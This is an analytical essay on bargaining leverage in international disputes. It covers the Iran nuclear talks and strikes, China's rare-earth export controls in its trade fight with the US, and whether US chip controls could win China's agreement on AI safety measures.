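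Some powerful Iranians had also learned to profit from the sanctions. Stanford Iranian Studies found that a construction group owned by the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, had used the sanctions to win contracts at the expense of private firms. It also estimated that the extra oil exports allowed by full relief would bring only a one-time increase of about 6 percent in Iran's output.

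### Talks, strikes and war

Trump returned to office in 2025 and resumed maximum pressure. American and Iranian negotiators began meeting in April, again with Oman as mediator, but disagreed over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. On June 13, two days before a planned sixth round, Israel attacked Iran. American forces struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on June 22.

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's working enrichment plants, but nobody outside Iran can say what happened to its uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the attacks. Britain, France and Germany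 brought back the UN sanctions that September, weeks before their right to do so expired, but this did not get inspectors back into those sites.

Iran and the United States were holding new talks when American and Israeli forces attacked again on February 28, 2026, and killed Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and shut the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April. Days later, the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports, which stranded loaded oil tankers, TRT World reported.

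In June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. It committed the United States to lifting all its sanctions on an agreed schedule and helping develop a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion, according to the text in AFP's *US releases text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026). Iran repeated that it would not build nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The memorandum left the future of enrichment to a final deal. China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) reported that the United States would also immediately allow Iranian oil exports.

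Fighting resumed in July, and the 60-day period for negotiating a final deal ended on August 17. Vice President JD Vance later proposed direct talks in a letter to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. But on November 12 Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to focus on crime and corruption at home, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The next day the IAEA reported regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran is storing uranium. The agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant there that it has never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

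In early December the talks were still stalled, the blockade was in force, and the two sides were exchanging occasional strikes. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that his country would negotiate if the Americans were sincere. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports him saying that, to earn Iran's trust, they would have to meet its seven demands or take other steps to build confidence. He also complained that the Americans had "bombed the negotiating table", as quoted in ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran has an interest in blaming Washington, but the United States or Israel did attack during negotiations in both 2025 and 2026, which will make American promises harder to believe.

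### Would more pressure have won a better deal?

In March 2015 Netanyahu told the US Congress that the alternative to a bad deal was a much better deal. He argued that if Iran walked out of the talks, it would come back because it needed an agreement more than the West did.

There is a good case that sustained pressure might have won a stricter deal. In 2003, fear of an American attack led Iran to scale back its weapons work with hardly any assurance in return. In 2013, Washington conceded on enrichment while Iran's oil income was still falling, and the interim agreement eased the pressure before Iran had accepted any long-term limits. The oil price fell by about half between mid-2014 and early 2015. If sanctions had still been tightening, Iran would have faced that fall with much less money and might have accepted fewer centrifuges, or limits that lasted longer than fifteen years.

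Supporters of more pressure can also argue that Trump's first term was not a fair test of it. Iran's exports recovered soon after reaching their lowest point, so Iran never had to show how long it could hold out. Trump's officials also demanded so much that Iran's refusal is weak evidence of how it would have answered a narrower demand.

Waiting was risky mainly because Iran was installing centrifuges faster than before. It added about 6,000 in the year before the interim deal, compared with about 4,500 in the previous two and a half years. After another year or two of pressure, Iran might have been only weeks from having enough material for a bomb. Obama might then have had to choose between accepting that and ordering an attack, which he expected to delay the program by three years at most.

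The sanctions also depended on China, India, Japan and South Korea keeping their purchases of Iranian oil low, and the other powers in the talks already favored allowing some enrichment. These countries might have held out for somewhat better terms, but they were unlikely to bear the costs indefinitely for an enrichment ban they considered unnecessary.

Bombing has since wrecked plants that the 2015 agreement only limited. Trump said in November that "long term, it's the only answer". But an attack does not get Iran to agree to anything, and inspectors now know much less about Iran's uranium than they did under the agreement. The June 2026 memorandum promised Iran broader sanctions relief than it got in 2015 but did not settle whether Iran could enrich uranium. More pressure in 2013 and 2014 might have won stricter or longer limits, but there is little sign that it would have persuaded Iran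 to give up enrichment.

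## China's rare-earth controls and the ways targets gain leverage

Iran kept installing centrifuges while the sanctions on it tightened. This gave it counter-leverage, which is bargaining power that the target of pressure builds for itself. One way to build it is to start doing something the opponent badly wants to prevent, then offer to stop in exchange for concessions. In 2025 China used a different method against the United States, restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American car and weapons makers need. Within three months Washington had lifted some restrictions of its own.

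### Bargaining with an unfinished bomb

*Playing With Proliferation* (Volpe 2024) explains how states have used nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb, to win concessions from Washington. The United States opposes the spread of nuclear weapons even to its allies, so a government that might build one can seek concessions in return for not doing so. But it has to make Washington believe both its threat to build a bomb if it is refused and its promise not to build one if it gets the concessions.

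A state gains little leverage from a nuclear weapons program that has barely begun. In the 1970s, South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a small one to get firmer American security commitments. South Korea could not yet make fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. The United States cut off its access to the technology for separating plutonium, and Park had little left to bargain with.

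An advanced program has the opposite weakness. If a government could build a bomb within weeks, Washington has little reason to trust its promise not to unless it first dismantles much of its program. The scientists, officers and officials behind the program will resist that. In 1994 North Korea could offer to freeze its plutonium production before it had made much plutonium. A decade later it had a growing stock, and stopping had become harder. Iran got a deal in 2015 despite having a large program, but only by giving up much of it, and Khamenei had to hold off hard-liners who thought this was too much.

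Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, finds a "sweet spot" between these extremes, around the point where a country becomes able to produce fissile material. The inequality used earlier for threats shows why leverage would rise and then fall. The United States is now the target, *t* is the chance that it faces a new nuclear power if it refuses to make concessions, and *a* is the chance if it makes them. Concessions therefore reduce the chance by *t* − *a*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *t* and *a* are 0.1 and 0 for a new program, 0.6 and 0.1 for a middling one, and 0.9 and 0.6 for an advanced one. The reduction rises from 0.1 to 0.5, then falls to 0.3.

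Volpe's successful cases include Japan, which hinted in the 1960s that it might keep its nuclear options open and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after Washington agreed to return Okinawa. Another is West Germany, which got a permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. But both were allies, which the United States was not going to bomb and had other reasons to keep content, so their cases are weak evidence of what an enemy can gain.

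*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines what happened after Iran went well past the middle zone. By October 2023 Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. At first this seemed to help. In March 2024 the United States talked its allies out of censuring Iran at the IAEA, partly for fear that Iran would speed up its program. That spring Iranian officials began openly threatening to build a bomb if Israel attacked. Israel struck Iran in April and October anyway, and in June 2025 it bombed the nuclear sites with American help. The article concludes that the program invited the attack it was meant to deter. By the time of that attack, however, Israel had also crippled Iran's allies and air defenses, and a new American president had dropped Washington's objections to a strike.

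### Cheap metals in expensive products

Rare earths are 17 elements that are fairly plentiful but hard to separate from one another. About 95 percent of the world's spending on them goes into permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. The strongest magnets contain neodymium and praseodymium, often with some dysprosium and terbium. Manufacturers use these magnets in electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors, missiles and data center equipment.

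In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets. In 2005 it made about 50 percent of the magnets.

Rare earths account for less than 1 percent of a vehicle's value, but a carmaker can't finish the car without the magnets made from them. A cutoff would therefore cost China's customers more in lost vehicle sales than it would cost China in lost magnet sales. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of China's broadest rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. That estimate counts all production exposed to the rules, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

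Japan felt this dependence in September 2010, after its coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with its ships near the Senkaku Islands. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan had stopped, and within days Japan released the captain. Beijing denied ordering a halt, and some scholars who studied Japanese customs data later doubted that one had occurred. China had also cut its export quotas for all customers that July, and it was pressing Japan in other ways, so any halt may not have been what led Japan to release the captain. Still, Japan and other countries concluded that they were vulnerable.

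### From the April rules to the Busan truce

On April 2, 2025, Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. Two days later, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and the magnets that contain them. NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) reports that American tariffs on Chinese goods soon reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 percent.

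Exports of the seven elements and their magnets fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or briefly closed factories. Even after shipments recovered, European prices were up to six times those in China, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) worried that applying for a license could force American companies to hand over trade secrets.

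The effect on defense firms is harder to trace. In 2024, China barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a forum held in September 2025, wrote that American officials were reluctant to admit the effect on the defense industry and had focused on getting supplies for civilian factories.

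The two governments met in Geneva in May and cut their tariffs for 90 days. The Americans also expected magnet shipments to resume, but Bessent complained that they were "not flowing as fast as previously agreed", Fortune (2025) reported. Beijing objected to new American guidance against using AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Washington then stopped some sales of jet-engine parts and chip-design software to China and moved to revoke Chinese students' visas. In London in June, Washington agreed to undo these steps in exchange for faster magnet licenses.

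The next round began on September 30, when the Commerce Department published its Affiliates Rule, which extended American export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China answered on October 9 with much wider rules that added five rare earths, processing equipment and battery technology. One of the five was holmium, which magnet makers had been adopting as a substitute for the metals restricted in April. From December, the rules would also have required a Chinese license for foreign-made goods in which certain Chinese materials made up more than 0.1 percent of the value, even if the goods never crossed a border. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On October 30 he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce.

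| Round in 2025 | What China eased | What the United States eased | When it had imposed this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May | Tariffs, and magnet exports in part | Most of the April tariffs | April |
| London, June | Magnet licenses | Curbs on chip-design software and jet-engine parts, student visa plan | May and June |
| July announcement | Disputed | The ban on Nvidia's H20 chip | April |
| Busan, October | The October rules, a ban on gallium and germanium sales, port fees, soybean purchases | The Affiliates Rule, some tariffs, port fees | February to October |

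### Did the minerals win the concessions?

Nearly everything Washington eased in these rounds was a measure it had introduced in 2025. It kept its 2022 ban on sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's controls therefore mostly reversed American escalation, part of which was a response to the magnet shortage.

The evidence of cause and effect is strongest for the London deal and the Affiliates Rule. Washington stopped the software sales after the magnets failed to arrive, and allowed the sales again in early July after reaching an agreement on magnets. Beijing issued its October rules nine days after the Affiliates Rule, and the two governments have since suspended both measures for the same periods.

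The H20 chip is the most quoted example, but a weaker one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of it, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). Bessent called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), though he had told Congress a month earlier that there was no quid pro quo. But China's Commerce Ministry said that Washington had approved the sales on its own initiative, after lifting the restrictions covered by the London deal, according to Pekingnology.

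Neither government's account is impartial. Lutnick had reason to present a favor to Nvidia as part of a good trade, and Beijing would not have wanted to owe anything for a second-rate chip. Nvidia's chief executive had met Trump days before the announcement. Export Compliance Daily noted that Lutnick also argued the H20 was by then only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and about equal to Huawei's best. In August the U.S. government arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from the sales, according to Fortune (2025). Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. They may have been holding out for better ones, but Beijing would hardly have turned the H20 away if it had fought hard for it. The minerals probably made Washington more willing to approve the chip, but so did Nvidia's lobbying and doubts about the ban.

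Trump's approval of the more powerful H200 after Busan did loosen the older controls. But Beijing held up those purchases too, so it seems unlikely that it had demanded the approval.

Another contributor to the ChinaFile forum argued that the magnet cutoff had wrongly convinced Washington that China had all the leverage, and that this belief led to a string of concessions. The contributor's list includes Washington's refusal to let Taiwan's president stop in New York and its failure to approve a $400 million arms package for Taiwan. But Trump also badly wanted a summit in Beijing, and the same contributor thinks Chinese officials used that desire to extract concessions. Nobody outside the White House can tell how much each motive mattered. The clearest effect of the mineral controls may be to deter Washington from further action. The forum contributor who wrote about the defense industry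 thought the risk of losing licenses was holding back any major expansion of the chip controls.

### What happened when the suspension ran out

China had suspended its October rules until November 10, 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May but did not settle the extension. In September, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to extend the truce until January 10, 2027 (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026). China confirmed this for the rare-earth rules on November 9, in a short statement that gave no reasons (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

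China also extended its suspension of extra tariffs, port fees and penalties on 11 American companies (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). It extended its suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 other American organizations as well (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). Two weeks later it allowed sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American civilian buyers until January 27, but kept the ban on American military users in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

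China never suspended the April 2025 licensing of the original seven elements, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift. It can therefore slow shipments of dysprosium and terbium without formally breaking the truce.

Washington tested the truce within a week by tightening its rules on AI chips in third countries. Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction" but let the suspensions stand. Three days later, Trump and Xi met warmly in Shenzhen but did not resolve the disputes over chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). So China's counter-leverage has not stopped every new American control. Xi may have judged this one too small to risk a crisis over, or he may be waiting until January to respond.

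### Enrichment, tests and export bans

North Korea's missile and nuclear tests are another kind of counter-leverage. They led Washington to negotiate in 2006 and probably made Kim feel safe enough to negotiate in 2018. The table compares the three kinds.

| | Enrichment | Weapons tests | Export restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years to build up, with leverage growing month by month | Immediate, after years of development | Weeks to hurt, after decades of building a dominant industry |
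| Reversibility | A state can ship out uranium and scrap centrifuges, but its engineers keep their skills | A state can stop testing but keeps what it learned | Officials can grant licenses at once, but customers remember |
| Cost to the user | Sanctions and isolation | Sanctions and isolation | Some lost sales now, and lost customers later |
| Risk of attack | High, especially close to a bomb | High at first, lower once the state has usable weapons | Low |

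Export restrictions look best on almost every count, but few countries could use them this way. Neither Iran nor North Korea has a product that the United States needs, although Iran's closing of the Strait of Hormuz during a war had a similar effect. Export restrictions also suit bargaining because a government can partly suspend them for two months at a time, and the other side can immediately see whether goods are arriving.

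The weakness of China's rare-earth controls as leverage is that China can't easily assure buyers of future supply. It can promise licenses, but it will still be able to withhold them unless it helps its customers build their own refineries. Washington may refuse a deal or attack when it doesn't believe a nuclear promise, but with minerals it can accept the deal and use the time to find other suppliers. The more painful the cutoff, the more it will spend on finding them.

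### Talks between equals, or a spiral

Counter-leverage should lead to a trade when each country loses more from its rival's restriction than it gains from its own. Suppose each of two countries has a restriction that is worth 3 to itself, because it slows the rival down, and does 10 of harm to the rival. If both lifted their restrictions, each would be 7 better off. But a country that values its own restriction at 12 will keep it and accept the retaliation. That fits what Washington did in 2025, when it traded away the software curbs and the Affiliates Rule but not the ban on its best chips. Controls meant to deny a rival technology are the hardest to trade, because the government that imposed them wants to do that harm.

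The INF Treaty was a trade of this kind, since Moscow wanted the Pershing IIs gone more than it wanted to keep its SS-20s. Reaching it took eight years, a Soviet walkout and a change of Soviet leader. Equal leverage makes a fair exchange possible, but both sides have to recognize that their leverage is equal. In April 2025 Washington and Beijing each seem to have thought the other would give way, and tariffs passed 100 percent before either realized it was wrong.

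Retaliation can also escalate when governments add restrictions to have something to trade, because the target can't tell a bargaining chip from an attack and responds with restrictions of its own. Triolo, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, calls "escalate to de-escalate" a dead end that causes collateral damage "without creating stable leverage". The record of 2025 only partly supports him. Each escalation led to talks and a truce within about two months, but the truces dealt mainly with the latest escalation and left the older dispute over semiconductors unresolved.

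Bargaining with export controls has another drawback. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP complained in July 2025 that using the controls as leverage in commercial talks sent "a dangerous signal" that security rules were negotiable. If Beijing drew that conclusion, it had a strong reason to write its October rules.

### How quickly the dependence can fall

A country has less reason to honor a truce if it expects to escape its rival's leverage soon. New refineries in the United States and higher output in Malaysia cut China's share of rare-earth refining from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, gives 84 percent for the metals used in magnets. If companies finish their planned projects on time, the IEA expects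 China's share to fall to 70 percent by 2035.

Magnets will take longer. Factories planned outside China could use only about a third of the rare earths that mines outside China are expected to produce by 2035. Existing plants and their planned expansions would meet less than a fifth of magnet demand outside China that year. New mines take about eight years to open on average, and few companies outside China make the specialized equipment. The IEA estimates that the investment needed is around $60 billion over ten years, which is small compared with the possible losses. Private companies are still reluctant to invest because Chinese producers have lower costs and Beijing could undercut a new rival by allowing more exports.

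Stockpiles would help sooner. The IEA estimates that a reserve covering a year of exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. But buyers would have to fill much of it with Chinese material exported under Chinese licenses.

Japan has reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths since 2010 but has not ended it. It now uses 30 percent less rare earth than it did then and is one of the few countries besides China that make rare-earth magnets. Yet when China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan in early 2026, industry participants told S&P Global that Japanese magnet makers and their customers abroad might face shortages. The United States started later and will probably remain exposed to a magnet cutoff well into the 2030s.

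## Do the conditions hold for US–China talks on AI?

The United States has leverage over China's AI industry, much as China has over American carmakers. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Washington has since tightened and loosened the controls several times, while the two governments have begun to discuss the risks of AI. Like CoCom, the controls are meant to keep a rival behind. Whether they could also lead China to accept limits on AI depends on the conditions that mattered in the earlier cases.

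### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which wanted to talk about misuse and extreme risks. China's delegation objected strongly to the chip controls. It came mainly from the Foreign Ministry department that handles relations with North America, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but they issued no joint statement and began no joint project. In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, just as it had seen earlier talks on climate change.

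That November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed on something AI should not do. The statement had no visible connection to the chip controls, which the United States tightened again about two weeks later.

After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration at first showed little interest in safety talks, and most of the bargaining over AI concerned chips. In May 2026, Trump visited Beijing and the two presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would produce a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls.

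In September, China's Commerce Ministry said the United States and China had held a first session on AI during their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So the two countries are discussing AI risk in the same channel as tariffs and the trade truce. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that when Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

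### What came out of Shenzhen

Expectations for the November round were fairly specific. Bessent said the two sides would share methods of testing models and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Someone on the Chinese side of the negotiations described similar plans to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss") reported that the September session had been short of time and that the two sides planned to take up concrete questions in November.

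Neither government appears to have announced any result from that round. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described it only as scheduled for that month. A week earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

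The clearest result on AI from the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen was the pledge, described by Bessent, to keep humans involved in major military operations. China's official account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), does not mention military AI. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, a point he had also made in September. It adds that they will draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military pledge would work.

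In the missile dispute of 1991, American officials also announced a firmer promise than Beijing did, and the two governments spent years arguing over what China had agreed to. A similar dispute could happen here, although a pledge to keep a human involved is so loose that either army could probably claim it already complies. As of early December 2026, the two countries had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither had accepted a limit on the AI it builds.

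### Leverage: chips that Beijing hesitates to buy

The gap in computing power between the US and China is large. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centers, built by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. Comparing single sites may exaggerate the gap, since China could spread its chips over more sites. Still, Chinese companies feel the shortage. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's forum in May that China's top AI firms wanted American chips for work that Chinese chips could not yet do.

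Some of those firms can get around the controls by buying smuggled chips or renting computing power abroad. The US rule of November 16 was meant to stop the renting. About a week later, Washington added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, and Caixin reported that one of them had links to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Each of these steps makes the controls more painful, but also shows how much computing power China had been getting despite them.

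Beijing's own policy is a bigger limit on American leverage. Washington allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, but Chinese orders have been few. Lee explains that earlier offers of the chip were "effectively dead on arrival" because Beijing delayed purchases while officials argued about whether the chips would deepen China's dependence. In the same forum, Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies adds that China is also reluctant because a Taiwanese company makes Nvidia's chips, so buying more would increase China's reliance on an island it claims.

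Beijing may simply want better chips than the H200. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own. If so, Beijing would find it much harder to refuse an offer of Nvidia's best chips, or of the machines for making them. But those are the goods Washington most wants to keep from China, and it has been willing to sell mainly what Beijing values less.

A country's AI capabilities also depend on more than chips. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year used less computing power in training than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to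 find better algorithms.

Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed to train a given model by two-thirds every year, and that labs in both countries learn these methods. A Chinese lab with a ninth of an American lab's computing power could then match the American lab's current model in two years. The American lab would have a better model by then, so the controls would have preserved its lead, but they would not have kept any particular ability out of China permanently. That matters for safety, because a model that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous even if a rival has a better one.

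The controls do real harm, but Washington's current offer gives it little leverage. They could give it substantial leverage if it were willing to sell its best technology.

### Resolve: a race that both governments want to win

In an interview after the May summit, quoted by Geopolitechs, Trump said of the AI race that "we are going to win it". He wanted some guardrails but said it was "a little hard" to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent went further in November, calling the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks.

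Xi presents AI as a matter of national standing and fairness. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he warned against creating "new historical injustices", presumably meaning that some countries would be shut out of the technology. *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma, 2026) describes his appearance there as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. China's handling of the H200 chip is better evidence of its resolve than speeches are, because Chinese companies are going without chips they want so that the country can build its own.

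American resolve has been less steady. Washington reversed its ban on the H20, approved the stronger H200, and then tightened the rules on rented computing power. Bessent has acknowledged differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen. Given this record, a Chinese official could reasonably expect the controls to loosen again without any concession from Beijing.

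The importance of resolve depends on what Washington wants. China would almost certainly hold out longer than the United States if Washington wanted it to stop developing advanced AI, because Beijing regards the technology as vital. But China has little reason to resist a request for a phone call when a Chinese model goes out of control.

### A demand that Washington has not made

The US chip controls still serve to deny China advanced chips rather than to pressure it into a deal, because no administration has told Beijing which steps on AI safety would get them lifted.

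In the earlier cases, the state applying the pressure also wanted arms limits. On AI, China has publicly asked for more limits than the United States has. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a similar disagreement on the day the two met in Shenzhen.

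China's position may be partly tactical. A country behind in a race has an interest in rules that slow the leader, and Beijing wants any global rules to center on the United Nations, where it would have many allies. Lee expects China to tighten its rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, while hurrying to deploy them. Even so, Washington could test Beijing's sincerity by proposing a specific limit. It has not done so, so it is hard to say that China is holding out.

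### Assurance: relief that the next president could cancel

If Washington did say what China must do to have the chip controls eased, a president could deliver some relief quickly. Trump approved sales of the H20 and the H200 without a vote in Congress. In this respect, the controls are more like the satellite sanctions of the 1990s, which presidents lifted soon after China made its pledges, than the Jackson–Vanik amendment.

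But Congress could write the controls into law and attach them to a defense bill that a president would hesitate to veto. Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, and those on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party have already objected to using security controls as bargaining chips. A president also could not guarantee China that a deal would survive the next presidential election, just as Biden could not guarantee this to Iran.

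Chips do have one advantage over most kinds of sanctions relief. An American president can freeze a bank account again, but can't easily take back a chip already running in a Chinese data center. If China received the chips first, it would need less trust in American promises, but the United States would have to trust China to keep its side of the bargain. Many in Congress would consider that reason enough to block the deal. Delivering the chips in installments would divide the risk, but Chinese companies would then depend on the next shipment, which Beijing's security officials want to avoid.

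Other governments and companies would also influence any deal. Japan and the Netherlands make much of the world's chipmaking equipment and have their own export controls, so Washington alone could not promise access to it. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo thought even the existing truce would stay fragile unless both presidents could restrain hard-liners at home.

### An opening inside China

The last condition on the checklist is that influential people in the target country stand to gain from a deal. Chinese AI companies would gain from better chips. Lee describes a contest between officials who put development first and "security hawks" who would accept American chips only as a stopgap. H200 orders have been scarce, which suggests that the hawks have been winning.

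There is also an opening for talks on safety that does not depend on chips. In May 2026 Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that China had begun to invest more in AI safety since the Geneva meeting. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. Singer concluded that concern about such risks was "no longer one-sided". American diplomats are therefore more likely than in 2024 to find people in Beijing who want a safety agreement for their own reasons.

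### Three explanations for the talks of 2026

One explanation for the talks, which Bessent favors, is that American strength led Beijing to negotiate. A second is that talks became possible because pressure had eased after the truce at Busan in October 2025 and the approval of the H200. A third is that new AI models frightened both governments. The most important was Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected users in the spring of 2026. According to Singer, Mythos and other leading models had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

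| Explanation | What it predicts | The record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American strength | China offers more when controls tighten or the American lead grows, and loses interest as it catches up | The dialogue began after Washington had loosened chip sales. The pledge on military AI came three days after it tightened them, but only in the American account |
| Easing pressure | Talks follow relief, and China delays or cancels them when Washington adds controls | Talks followed the truce. Xi met Trump despite the new controls, but the November round produced no announced result |
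| Shared alarm | Talks follow new models and incidents whatever happens to the controls, and they focus on misuse and accidents | Talks followed the release of Mythos, and the agenda was testing, incident warnings and keeping models from criminals |

The first explanation fits the timing poorly. The United States was also ahead in 2024, and its controls on chips were stricter then, but China used the Geneva meeting to complain about them. Beijing had also long wanted a dialogue, as McGuire acknowledges. Washington was the less willing party in 2025, so the talks depended on the Americans changing their minds, which pressure on China can't explain.

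Alarm over Mythos can explain the move toward talks. Bessent had urged American banks to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and he described the planned protocol as a way to keep the models from non-state actors. Lee reports that Chinese officials first dismissed Mythos as American hype or a pretext for new restrictions, then began to worry about their own telecom networks and infrastructure. She attributes at least part of the momentum before the May summit to the release of Mythos.

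But Beijing's alarm is hard to separate from American strength here, because Mythos was an American model. According to Lee, Beijing feared that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools and deny them to China, while Chinese systems remained exposed. This is close to McGuire's prediction that China will see more value in an agreement once it fears American AI. However, nobody has shown that chip controls on China contributed to Beijing's fear of Mythos. The controls matter to McGuire's argument only if China would otherwise have had a similar model.

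Easing pressure probably helped by making it politically possible for the two presidents to meet three times in seven months. But it was not enough on its own, since allowing H20 sales in the summer of 2025 did not lead to safety talks. The November tightening does not fit any of the three explanations well, because China protested but went ahead with the summit. A clearer test would come if Beijing postponed a round of the AI dialogue soon after new controls, or if a Chinese lab caught up and the government still wanted to talk. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

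### Chips for safety

If controls can't produce an agreement without a demand attached, Washington could offer to sell China better chips in return for commitments on AI safety. Singer argues that the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024, and considers a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". Singer instead proposes a narrow conversation about extreme risks, which each country would manage out of self-interest. The two countries could begin by discussing how to test models and how to organize "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

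That alternative is also an argument against the trade. If China already has its own reasons to test its models for dangerous abilities, the United States would be trading chips for something it could get without them. Offering chips might even give Beijing a reason to hold back on safety until it received an offer. The chips would also help Chinese labs build more powerful models, including ones that the safety commitments might not cover.

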